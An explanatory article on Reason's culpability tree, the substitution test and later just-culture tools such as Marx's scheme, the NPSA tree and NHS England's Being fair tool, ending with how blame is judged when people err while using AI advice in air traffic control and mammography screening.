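# Reason's culpability tree, the substitution test and their use in AI incidents

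## Reason's culpability tree, the substitution test and later versions

A culpability tree is a flowchart for deciding how much blame a person deserves for an act that contributed to an accident or a near miss. The best known appears in "Engineering a Safety Culture", a chapter of the British psychologist James Reason's 1997 book on accidents in hazardous industries. One branch of the tree is the substitution test, a thought experiment that Reason took from Neil Johnston, a specialist in human factors. Airlines, railways and hospitals have since made their own versions. The same questions about blame now come up when people make mistakes while working with AI systems, and when staff report incidents inside the companies that build them.

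An organisation that wants to prevent accidents needs its people to describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes. If it punishes every error, they keep quiet. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a primer, cites testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors. Punishing nobody fails too. Reason argues that people on the front line know who the "cowboys" are, and that watching them go unpunished every day damages morale and the credibility of the rules. Colleagues are also the people a reckless worker is most likely to hurt.

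Reason therefore rejects both extremes. He criticizes a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning, who held that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. Every pilot errs sooner or later, so that rule would justify dismissing every pilot. Reason wants a just culture, an atmosphere of trust in which people report safety information and know which conduct is unacceptable. This requires someone to define the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

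In this literature, an unsafe act is a person's error or rule violation that contributes to an accident or near miss. An error is a slip if the action does not go as intended. For example, a nurse in the training exercises in Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance's *The Incident Decision Tree* picks up an ampoule of hepatitis B vaccine instead of tetanus vaccine and notices only when she throws away the packaging. A lapse is similar, but the person forgets a step. An error is a mistake if the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong for the goal. Another nurse in the exercises, newly qualified, is told to "draw up a syringe" of an antibiotic and injects it, when the ward sister meant an oral syringe of syrup.

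A violation is a departure from a safe operating procedure, usually deliberate but without intent to harm. In law, negligence is failure to foresee and avoid a harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen. The person's actual state of mind is irrelevant. Someone who fires a gun at another person, sincerely believing it is empty, is negligent if any reasonable person would have realised that it might be loaded. Recklessness, also a legal term, is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who foresees that an operation may kill the patient is not reckless if the risk is justified.

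### The 1997 tree

Several unsafe acts usually contribute to an accident, and the investigator applies the tree to each one separately. The tree's questions and verdicts are as follows.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the person intend the action? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Did the person intend the consequences? | Sabotage, malevolent damage, suicide | Go to 3 |
| 3. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
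| 4. Was there a medical condition behind it? | Substance abuse with mitigation | Substance abuse without mitigation |
| 5. Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures? | Go to 6 | Go to 7 |
| 6. Were the procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? | Possible reckless violation | System-induced violation |
| 7. Does the act pass the substitution test? | Go to 9 | Go to 8 |
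| 8. Were training, selection or experience deficient? | System-induced error | Possible negligent error |
| 9. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless error, but corrective training or counselling indicated | Blameless error |

"System-induced" means that the investigator traces the act to poor training, selection or procedures, and not to the person's fault.

Reason puts intention first because he borrows from criminal law the idea that a guilty act normally needs a guilty mind. If someone intended both the act and the harm, the case is probably one for the police. Question 5 changes a little with the type of error. For a slip, the investigator asks what the person was doing when it happened. A slip during a deliberate violation counts as more culpable than the same slip during proper work, because breaking the rules raises both the chance of an error and the chance that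 it ends badly. Question 6 protects people who break a rule because it is wrong or unworkable and the job still has to get done. The person's history, covered in question 9, does not affect how culpable this particular error was. Some people are more absent-minded than others, and Reason suggests talking tactfully with them about another job in the company.

Reason illustrates question 4 with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi. (He dates the event to 1975, but the official report that appears to cover it, *14/1975 Boeing 747-136, G-AWNJ, 3 September 1974*, puts it in 1974.) Air traffic control gave a height of "seven five zero zero". The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the unusually high airfield. When the aircraft came out of cloud, the crew saw the ground a little more than 200 feet beneath them, and the captain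 reacted in time. The co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday in India and was taking unauthorised drugs for it that cause drowsiness and nausea. Reason classes this as substance abuse with mitigation, which he finds reprehensible but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

A healthy pilot might also mishear a number over the radio, but this doesn't help the co-pilot, because the drug question settles his case before anyone reaches the substitution test. Reason and Hobbs dealt with this in 2001 by adding a "foresight test", which the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) describes. The investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a safety-critical error more likely, such as working under the influence of a drug, clowning around on the job or becoming exhausted by a double shift. If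 so, the person is possibly culpable, but there may be other reasons for the behaviour, so the investigator still goes on to the substitution test.

### The substitution test

In Johnston's test, the investigator imagines someone else in the person's place, from the same line of work and with comparable qualifications and experience. The investigator then asks whether this substitute would likely have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time to the people involved. If the answer is "probably not", the act passes the test. The test includes how events looked at the time because an investigator who knows the ending can easily imagine a wiser substitute who would have seen it coming.

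Blame is inappropriate when the test is passed, because the cause lies in the situation the two people share. Replacing the first person with the second would leave the hazard in place. In Johnston's words, blame after a pass serves only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims".

Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that, in those circumstances, they would not have committed the same or a similar unsafe act. If they answer "probably not", the person is again not to blame. Later in the chapter he words the test a third way, asking whether some equally competent and well-motivated person could make, or has made, the same kind of error.

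He treats these as versions of one test, but they give different answers for rare slips. In the case of the nurse with the wrong vaccine, a substitute would almost certainly have behaved differently, since nearly any nurse picks up the right ampoule on nearly any day. She therefore fails the test on Johnston's wording, read literally, and if her training was sound she ends at "possible negligent error". But she passes on the peer question, because no honest colleague could be sure of never doing the same. The looser wordings fit Reason's view that slips are in general the least blameworthy errors. Their drawback is that if the question is only whether a competent person *could* do such a thing, it is hard to think of a slip that would fail.

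Failing the substitution test does not by itself make a person culpable. Reason's example is the Clapham Junction rail disaster. The collision on 12 December 1988 killed 35 people and injured 484, according to the chief inspector's comments on *Report 19/2018* (2018) from RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator. A signalling technician had left a redundant but still live wire in place. According to the railway journalist Ford in *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August accident*, the technician was overtired and undertrained, and neither clipped the wire off nor wrapped its bare end in insulating tape. A properly trained technician would have done both, so the act fails the substitution test. The investigator then asks about training. The man was largely self-taught, hardworking and keen to do a good job, but he had picked up bad habits because nobody trained or supervised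 him adequately. The act is therefore classed as a system-induced error, which Reason regards as largely blameless.

### Where Reason draws the line

Reason draws the firm line between the two substance-abuse verdicts. Sabotage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs are wholly unacceptable and call for very severe sanctions, possibly from the courts. He treats the verdicts from "substance abuse with mitigation" down to "possible negligent error" as a grey area, where each case needs careful judgment. Everything else is blameless unless there are aggravating factors the tree leaves out.

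That large grey area includes deliberate breaches of good procedures, which are surely what most workers mean when they complain about cowboys. Judging by its position in the diagram, it also includes breaches of unworkable procedures, where Reason says the problem lies more with the system than with the individual. The tree therefore gives clear answers at its two ends but leaves much of the middle to the user's judgment.

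Reason writes that perhaps "90 per cent or more" of acts fall at the harmless end, but he bases the figure on experience and cites no study. Seven years later, in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network report, he wrote that "general indications" from aviation organisations put the culpable share at around 10 per cent, again without data. Even a proper count would show only how often organisations *judge* acts culpable, which depends partly on the tool they use.

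Reason also does not expect punishment to teach the culprit much. He summarises the psychology as showing that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment. The case for sanctions is that they show everyone else where the boundary is and rid them of a dangerous colleague.

### Marx: knowing the rule and knowing the risk

Marx wrote his primer for hospital executives who wanted staff to report errors in blood transfusion. He uses four labels, which can overlap in a single event: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. The case that best distinguishes them involves a new phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood samples, on an early-morning shift.

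The phlebotomist checks the patient's armband and takes the blood. The bright lights annoy the patient, so the phlebotomist hurries to turn them off. She then takes the tubes to the nurses' station to label them, although she knows that a strict procedure requires labelling at the bedside. A nurse puts down an unlabelled tube nearby. The phlebotomist mistakes it for one of her own that has rolled away and labels it with her patient's details. The laboratory matches blood to the wrong sample, and the patient has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

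Marx finds human error, negligence and a knowing violation here, but no recklessness, because the worker mislabelled the tube inadvertently and saw no significant risk in doing the job at the station. She fares worse on Reason's tree. She knowingly violated a procedure, and if it was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the verdict is "possible reckless violation". Her knowledge of the rule is enough for that verdict, whereas Marx also considers whether she was aware of the risk.

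Whether the hospital should discipline her depends on what it thinks discipline is for, and Marx compares three policies. The first judges staff by outcome. Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to score nurses' medication errors this way. A nurse received one to five points for the type of error, a few more for the drug and how she gave it, and then 5 if no harm followed or 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence, so a death was enough on its own. A drunk nurse whose error caused no harm could score between 10 and 20. Under such a scheme, the phlebotomist is punished for her patient's reaction, which she neither intended nor controlled.

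Under the second policy, employers punish people for breaking rules, often only when the violation was intentional. The phlebotomist is guilty under this policy too. Marx objects that some violations are right, such as when following the procedure would injure the patient, and that many others are how everyone works. At one US airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly because of habits that had developed without anyone realising how much risk they added. An employer who punishes every such case will stop hearing about them. Facing punishment, the phlebotomist would probably have said that she followed procedure and didn't know how the tube got the wrong label.

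Discipline by risk, the third policy, reserves punishment for people who knowingly take a significant and unjustifiable risk, so it would not punish her. Negligence remains the hard case, because the negligent person should have seen the risk but did not. Marx quotes both sides of an old legal argument about it. One side holds that you cannot deter people from a danger they are unaware of. The other, from the commentary to the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, holds that the threat of punishment gives everyone a motive to pay attention. Marx favors letting negligent people report safely and cites "tremendous reductions in adverse events" in aviation and industrial safety, but he gives no figures.

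By 2007 Marx had a simpler scheme, which he explained in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have convinced themselves is fine, such as not confirming two identifiers because the nurse knows who the patient is. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way. Managers coach people out of at-risk behaviour. They punish recklessness whether or not anyone got hurt. The phlebotomist's shortcut is at-risk behaviour, so she gets coaching.

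Marx acknowledges, however, that the boundary of recklessness moves. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for walking into the operating theatre without scrubbing, but the same surgeon may skip hand hygiene half the time on ward rounds without being challenged, because the local culture has come to accept it. Official summaries of the scheme also shift the boundary. A table in the *System-Focused Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, credits Marx and pairs the three categories with "support", "coach" and "sanction", but it describes reckless behaviour as conscious and deliberate violation of procedures and policies. Marx had argued against this rule-based test, which would again class the phlebotomist as reckless.

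### The NPSA Incident Decision Tree

In Britain, the pressure for a tool came from suspensions. *The Incident Decision Tree*, by Meadows, Baker and Butler, reports that the National Health Service (NHS) most often responded to incidents by suspending the clinicians involved pending an investigation, although research traced most incidents to failures of the system. According to the National Audit Office's *The Management of Suspensions of Clinical Staff* (2003), hospital and ambulance trusts in England excluded over 1,000 clinical staff from work for more than a month each between April 2001 and July 2002. The exclusions lasted 47 weeks on average for doctors and 19 for other staff. Cover, management time and lawyers cost £29 million a year, on top of £11 million in pay for the excluded staff, and the average doctor's exclusion cost £188,000. Only 40% of the doctors and 44% of the other staff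 returned to work.

These totals cover exclusions of every kind, including those over personal conduct. Professional competence was the reason in 44% of the doctors' cases and 19% of the rest. The auditors found that trusts had sometimes excluded clinicians after an incident despite evidence of systemic failure, but did not say how often. The authority that advised trusts on doctors' performance provided better evidence that many suspensions were needless. In a sample of 36 referrals, it identified alternatives to suspension in 30.

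The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which the government set up in 2001, adapted Reason's tree for managers facing this decision. One NHS trust adopted the tool in November 2004, and the version in its rules, *Guidelines for the Conduct of Formal Investigations*, has four tests in a fixed order.

The deliberate harm test comes first and uses Reason's two questions about intention. If the person meant harm, the manager considers suspension and referral to the police. Next is the incapacity test, for ill health or substance abuse. The options there are occupational health referral, adjusted duties or sick leave, which are much milder than the severe sanctions Reason had in mind for recreational drugs. If the person had a known medical condition, the manager also asks whether they took an unacceptable risk by exposing patients to it.

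In the foresight test, the manager asks whether the person departed from agreed protocols, whether those protocols were available, workable, intelligible, correct and "in routine use", and whether the person took an unacceptable risk. The phrase about routine use is new, and it helps staff on wards where everyone ignores the protocol. An earlier draft, which the National Audit Office printed, used the words "knowingly" and "reckless" in these questions. The final version drops both, so the manager no longer has to decide at this point what was in the person's mind.

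The substitution test comes last. If a colleague with comparable qualifications and experience would have done the same, the result is "system failure" and the trust reviews the system. If not, the manager looks for deficiencies in training, experience or supervision, and then for mitigating circumstances. The person faces possible suspension or referral to a disciplinary or regulatory body only if the manager finds neither. The question keeps Johnston's strict "would", so the nurse with the wrong vaccine is likely to fail this test too unless her manager interprets it generously.

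Other organisations have adapted the same tests. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* drops incapacity as a separate test and, like Reason's tree, ends with personal history. A version for the oil company Shell, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces, extends the questions to supervisors and managers. Its responses range from praise to dismissal. NHS England's *A just culture guide* has replaced the NPSA tree, and a *Being fair tool* followed in 2025.

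Reason wanted a "jury" of the person's peers to answer the substitution question. The NPSA gave its flowchart to clinical directors, heads of nursing and personnel staff. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to the whole approach over who gets to judge.

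## Dekker's objection: who draws the line

Reason wanted organisations to agree on principles for drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Dekker (2008) answers in *Just culture* that who gets to draw the line matters more than where it goes. In his view, culpability is a judgment that people make after an act, not a feature of the act that an investigator can discover, and they could have described the same act differently.

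Cromie's slides from Trinity College Dublin, *Just Culture’s shifting “line in the sand”*, give two lists of facts about the driver in the 2013 train crash near Santiago de Compostela, Spain. In the first, he was going at twice the speed limit while on his mobile phone, and he had reportedly boasted about how fast he drove trains. Four days after the crash he faced 79 counts of homicide. In the second, the speeds he had boasted about were normal and legal on the high-speed stretches of the line, and the phone call came from a railway inspector. During the call, which lasted 1 minute and 42 seconds, the train covered more than five kilometres and he lost track of where he was. The infrastructure company had not installed equipment to limit the train's speed, and in 2017 its safety director faced charges too. Both lists can be true, but someone who reads only the first will probably think the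 driver was reckless.

### The tree's own questions

Dekker argues that several of the tree's questions each call for a further judgment. Even the question about intention, which looks easy because hardly anyone in a hazardous industry means to hurt people, requires someone to establish what the person intended. Dekker asks who that should be and what expertise they need.

Dekker thinks the question about knowing violations is worse. Written procedures never cover every situation, so people constantly adapt them to get the work done. Calling an adaptation a "violation" already implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong. After an accident, it is also easy to find a procedure that was available, workable and correct for the task, and to forget the dilemma the worker faced.

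Training that one person judges deficient may seem normal, or even above the industry standard, to another. The signalling technician at Clapham Junction escaped blame because investigators judged his training inadequate. If every technician of his generation had learned the job the same way, a manager could have called his training standard.

Negligence has the same problem. The usual definition refers to the "normal" standard in a community, to "reasonable" skill and to what a "prudent" person would do. Anyone applying it must decide what is normal and how far below normal counts as negligent.

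Dekker does not think such judgments are impossible, and he allows that questions like the tree's "may form a good start". He objects to guidance that tells organisations to draw a clear line and treats the matter as settled. He is blunter in "Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures", the opening chapter of the third edition of his book *Just Culture* (2016): "there really is no line. There only are people who draw it."

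The people who draw the line have their own interests. A hospital risk manager who fears a lawsuit may prefer to find one nurse at fault. A 2003 European directive required states not to prosecute people who report aviation incidents, except for gross negligence, but let them decide what counts as gross negligence. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *Just culture*, argue that a flowchart can make this problem worse because it makes a manager's choice look like an objective finding. They call the practice "just-culture-by-algorithm" and mainly criticize Marx's three categories.

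Reason could accept much of this, since he left a large grey area in his tree and called for careful judgment there. Dekker's argument also doesn't imply that all judgments are equally good. A panel that reads the procedure and talks to the person's colleagues has better grounds for its judgment than a manager who does neither. But Dekker does show that the panel cannot get those grounds from the flowchart.

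### Backward-looking and forward-looking accountability

Dekker's main example is a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand. Three patients died during or soon after his operations, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker offers other ways to understand the deaths. The country may have done too little to integrate foreign doctors, or surgeons may need regular skill checks, as pilots have every six months. The hospital lacked quality control, and the surgeon testified that he had no regular junior staff and had to operate with medical students.

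Each account leads to a different remedy. If the deaths are a crime, accountability is backward-looking, and the authorities find the culprit and punish him. If they are a problem of training or organisation, accountability can be forward-looking, and people ask what to do about the problem and who is responsible for doing it. Dekker insists that this excuses nobody. He argues that blame may make people less accountable because they stop giving accounts of what happened.

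Still, a professional college had already found that the surgeon managed seven cases incompetently. A future patient would want to know whether he was competent to operate, whichever account was right. A hospital can restrict a surgeon's practice without punishing him, but someone must first judge his competence.

In the third edition, Dekker develops the forward-looking approach into a restorative just culture. An organisation with a retributive culture asks which rule someone broke, who did it, how bad it was and which manager gets to decide. Dekker includes schemes like Marx's here, as "shades of retribution". Under the restorative approach, people start with three other questions:

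- Who is hurt?
- What do they need?
- Whose obligation is it to meet that need?

When Marx's phlebotomist mislabels a blood tube, the patient is hurt and needs treatment and an honest explanation. The phlebotomist may need support, and the hospital may owe both of them a better way to label blood at the bedside. Staff can be seriously hurt too. Dekker and Nyce begin with a Seattle nurse whose hospital suspended and then dismissed her after a child in her care died of a drug overdose. She killed herself seven months after the child's death.

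The restorative questions also need judges, since someone has to decide who was hurt and who owes what. Dekker advises organisations to decide in advance who will handle an incident, and to draw on both the person involved in the incident and the expertise of that person's peers. He also advises against having the person's direct manager deal with them first. This is close to Reason's jury of peers, and the book says that organisations can mix the two approaches.

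### Do people draw the line in different places?

If culpability were plain from the facts, people given the same facts should agree about it. Cromie and Bott tested this in 2016 with aircraft maintenance staff at one company. In one scenario, a junior technician uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, costing the company $200,000. Staff chose between no discipline, three grades of warning, and dismissal.

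The scenario then adds that the company kept only one of the correct tools because it was expensive. Another unit was using it, and George would have had to wait an hour. He had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. His manager's last words, before leaving for a safety board meeting, were "that task better be done when I get back". George had also learned that morning, from his doctor's letter, that he needed more tests on a lump on his head.

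Cromie reports that the staff reasoned in line with just culture, taking this kind of context into account, but started from different levels of discipline. Answers varied among six sites, and North American staff were more punitive than Europeans. Longer-serving staff were more lenient than newer staff. The slides give the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to tell how often George's fate would depend on where he worked.

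Managers were more lenient than operational staff, which is awkward for both Reason and Dekker. Reason relies on peers to protect people from unfair blame, and Dekker worries about what the powerful do to the less powerful. At this company, a manager might have judged George less harshly than fellow technicians would have.

*Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* (Schuit and Scott, 2021) surveyed 291 pilots and 41 managers, mostly at European airlines. The line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour was clear to 71% of the pilots but only 49% of the managers, who usually draw it. About half of each group thought their airline applied standards consistently. Both groups also thought that a pilot who broke a procedure was more likely to be disciplined if the violation caused danger, although discipline in a just culture is not supposed to depend on luck.

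Before the survey, Schuit and Scott interviewed 17 pilots and managers, gave them Reason's tree and asked them to apply it to an incident they knew about. Everyone struggled except two managers who already used a similar chart. One pilot complained that the tree was a judgmental tool "and we are no judges".

Yet three quarters of both the managers and the pilots surveyed thought a decision tree would be a good way to decide culpability at their airline. Its objectivity was important to 40% of managers but 21% of pilots. Most people in both groups said such tools could only be guidelines. So the survey supports Dekker's claim that the line is unclear, but gives little support for abandoning the trees. The exact percentages are uncertain, because only 41 managers took part and the overall response rate was 37%.

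Dekker and Nyce cite a survey of almost 2,000 staff at 12 US healthcare facilities as evidence about power. Doctors viewed their hospitals' handling of errors most favourably, and nurses least favourably. Staff widely believed that discipline depended on who made the mistake. These results are what one would expect if hospitals treat doctors more gently, but they show only what staff perceived. A direct test would compare what happened to doctors and nurses after similar errors.

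### What happens to reporting

Dekker argues on practical grounds that fear of blame stops people from reporting. He cites a 2002 article by Ruitenberg as the source for a 50% drop in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors brought a case against air traffic controllers over a near miss. Dekker does not give the number of reports or the period covered, so the figure is hard to assess.

Dekker also gives an example from New Zealand, where four people died when an airliner crashed near Palmerston North in 1995. The surviving pilots faced manslaughter charges, and prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recorder. Other pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, and the country had to change its law on the use of recordings.

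Both cases involve criminal prosecution, whereas Reason designed his tree for employers. It is less certain whether milder responses have the same effect. Schuit and Scott asked pilots and managers what would happen if airlines took more action after each incident, where "action" could mean anything from a compliment to discipline. They found that 46% of pilots expected less reporting, while 49% of managers expected more. Pilots presumably know better what pilots would do, but both groups were only making predictions.

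In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason describes how British Airways promised not to discipline crews for reporting incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have acted as they did. This exception drew a vague line, but crews still filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990. The airline had also introduced a new reporting system, so the promise may not explain the whole increase, but the rise shows that reporting can grow under a policy that still allows some discipline.

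### Restorative practice at Mersey Care

The best-known trial of Dekker's alternative took place at Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in north-west England with about 8,000 staff. Over 18 months, the trust replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved in an incident. It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, and set out to remove judgmental language from its policies. Staff volunteers promoted the new approach across its sites.

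Kaur, de Boer and colleagues evaluated the results in *Restorative Just Culture* (2019). In two operational units, disciplinary and suspension cases fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18% a year between 2014 and 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. Kaur and colleagues estimate the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's costs. In an account published by NHS England (2019), the trust reported that disciplinary investigations fell by 54% in two years while the workforce more than doubled.

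The study compares the trust before and after it adopted the restorative approach, but not with a similar trust that didn't, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the approach caused. Suspensions fall when managers are told to stop suspending people, so the drop shows that managers followed the policy but doesn't show that care became safer. The rise in reports is more interesting, but Kaur and colleagues had to assume that the true number of incidents stayed about the same.

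The savings are the weakest part. Half of them were attributed to the new culture by assumption, and most of the fall in salary spending came in a single year. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, the trust spent £157 million on salaries in each of the two years before the change, £143 million the next year and £154 million the year after that.

The evaluation was also not independent. Kaur and colleagues write that the researchers had no part in the reforms, but the five authors include Dekker, Joe Rafferty and Amanda Oates. NHS England's *Creating and maintaining a restorative ‘Just and Learning’ culture* identifies Rafferty and Oates as Mersey Care's chief executive and workforce director. The interviewees were mostly managers and senior specialists, including the chief executive and workforce director. Frontline staff would have been better placed to say whether they still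 feared blame.

Later research has not filled the gap. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Supportive and non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress among the staff involved. However, most of the studies used questionnaires given at a single point in time, and none followed staff over time to see whether such responses changed how much they reported. There is therefore a reasonable case that restorative practice is kinder to staff, but the claim that it leads to more reports or safer care still needs a proper test.

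### Two weaknesses of the substitution test

The people who apply the substitution test usually know the outcome of the incident. Dekker points out in his book that people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was.

Johnston's phrase about how events looked at the time is meant to guard against this, but people told to ignore what they know do not forget it. Reason's jury of peers helps because colleagues know how confusing the work can be and may remember their own near misses. But they also know the outcome, and the maintenance study suggests that they can be harsh. An organisation could describe the situation to the jury without the outcome, though Reason does not ask for this in his chapter.

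The second weakness is that a bad habit passes the test if everyone shares it. Dekker's book describes nurses who scan a barcode label that a colleague has stuck on the wall behind the patient, because their scanners can read only flat, high-contrast labels. If this led to a wrong dose, the act would pass the test, because any other nurse on the ward would have scanned the same label.

The usual reply is that passing the substitution test clears the nurse but doesn't show that the habit is safe, so the hospital should look at the scanners. Dekker describes a similar case from surgery. An anaesthetist reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and took the vial beside it, which held more of the paralysing drug. Both vials had yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient came to no harm. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake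 and knew about the danger, but none of them had spoken out. He easily passes Reason's peer question, and the useful response is to change the vials or the drawer.

This reply works only if someone follows up on the error. If a hospital records "blameless error" and closes the file, it protects the anaesthetist but leaves the next patient at risk.

The result also depends on whom the investigator counts as a peer. The nurse passes if she is compared with others on her own ward, but might fail if she is compared with nurses at a hospital with better scanners. Johnston's wording leaves the choice open. Reason's tree limits this problem, because a nurse who knows that she is breaking a rule never reaches the substitution test. Reason does think, however, that a similar test can help judge whether the rule was workable.

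### The Being fair tool

In May 2025 the English health service replaced its 2018 just culture guide with NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which incorporates several of these criticisms. It opens with Dekker's three restorative questions. Managers may use the rest only if an inquiry into the incident raises concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. That inquiry must be systems-based, meaning that it examines how people, equipment and working conditions interacted. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must then apply the tool together.

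The order of the tests has also changed, and the substitution test, which came last in the NPSA tree, now comes first. The two staff members answer it from the findings of the inquiry. If peers would have acted the same way, the staff members normally stop using the tool and the inquiry into the system continues. If not, or if they are unsure, they check the person's training, background and supervision. If they find a gap in any of these, they also return to the inquiry into the system. If they find none, they then consider whether there were workable protocols, whether there are signs of recklessness or intended harm, whether the person was ill or had used drugs or alcohol, and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

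This answers Dekker's complaint that investigators start with the individual, and it stops a single manager from deciding alone. It also partly deals with shared habits. Even after a pass, staff can continue with the tool if they still worry that someone was reckless, wilfully neglectful or malicious.

But the tool does not define recklessness or wilful neglect, so two teams at different hospitals could still draw the line in different places. Both departments belong to the employer, and neither the patient, the person under scrutiny nor that person's peers take part in the decision. The investigators know the outcome, so hindsight can affect their findings before anyone reaches the first question. Dekker's questions come first, but no later step depends on the answers.

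Rare slips remain a problem too. If the wrong-vaccine case raised concerns about the nurse's fitness to practise, she would probably fail this substitution test as well. With sound training, a workable protocol and no other excuse, she would reach the final step, where the options range from extra training to disciplinary action.

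## Judging a person who erred while working with AI

EU aviation law defines just culture as one that protects front-line staff from punishment for actions, omissions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Blame therefore depends partly on what a person had the chance to learn, much as it does in Reason's tree, where poor training excuses an error.

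In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, consider a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from an AI assistant shortly before something goes wrong. They point out that controllers get no formal training in machine learning, so it is easy to argue that whatever a controller did with the assistant was commensurate with their training. The assistant may also be a black box, so that nobody can follow how it reached its suggestion. They think the organisation is responsible for the black box, and that engineers, testers and safety staff share that responsibility.

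This defence works for an untrained controller, but an employer can easily remove it by providing a course. Baumgartner and Malakis wonder whether controllers should learn about topics like overfitting and hyper-parameter selection. A controller who had taken such a course would no longer count as untrained, but might be no better at recognising a bad suggestion. On Reason's tree, the verdict could then move from "system-induced error" to "possible negligent error". A fair investigator would check whether the training covered the kind of failure that occurred, not just whether the controller attended.

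### What oversight can demand

In a 2023 issue of EUROCONTROL's magazine, *Just Culture…Revisited*, Baumgartner and Malakis call for redefining just culture for AI. Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law, thinks the principle "should not be amended", but he also thinks it would be unfair to put all the responsibility on the people who oversee the machine.

Franchina describes cases in which a controller follows a wrong suggestion from the AI, or does not follow a correct one and an incident follows. He asks whether the controller has a duty to follow the AI, and whether its suggestion can serve as evidence. Hindsight bias is especially strong when the AI was right, because the log shows that the correct answer was on the controller's screen. Reviewers can easily forget how many bad suggestions the same controller may have rightly ignored.

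Franchina proposes that courts deciding liability keep the usual tests of intent and causation when a human supervises the AI or the AI is transparent, and adapt them when it acts autonomously or is opaque. But in the most common case, a controller with a black-box assistant, a human is supervising an opaque system, so courts would have to both keep the tests and adapt them.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin points out that people who watch a mostly reliable machine gradually stop noticing its faults. People also trust machines too much. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided participants through a simulated fire emergency. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route. If the law requires people to catch errors that they can't reliably catch, the operator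 becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a bad design.

American courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Htin applies the formula to a hospital that buys an AI tool to find tumours that doctors can't see. He argues that the burden of checking such a tool approaches infinity, so the formula gives no sensible standard for the doctor. He would put duties on the hospital and the developer instead. The hospital would have to design the work so that people can really intervene, and train them on how the tool fails. If the developer's system caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard.

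A way of judging errors that suits pilots may not meet the legal requirements for public officials. Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, uses Dekker's work to question whether personal sanctions make automated decisions in government any safer, and asks whether accountability could mean learning from mistakes and compensating people for harm. But she also notes that officials exercise public power and the rule of law requires them to answer for it before the courts.

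### Counting the substitutes

An investigator applying the substitution test usually has to imagine what a comparable person would have done. When the error involved AI advice, there is sometimes data on this, because researchers have given the same wrong advice to groups of comparable professionals and counted how many followed it.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the tool, even though practice should have improved the readers' results in the second round.

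Suppose a person passes Johnston's test if more than half of comparable people would have made the same error. The median reader missed 61% of these cancers with the tool and 29% without it. On average, then, a reader who missed one of them with the tool passes, and a reader who missed it unaided fails. An investigator needs both numbers, because a cancer that most readers miss with or without AI was hard to see, but if most miss it only with AI, the hospital should look at the tool. The result also limits Htin's argument about the infinite burden of checking, since the readers found most of these tumours when they worked alone.

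The tool also marked suspicious areas in 14 cases without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. A reader who wrongly recalled one of these women would still pass the substitution test, but could hardly blame the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

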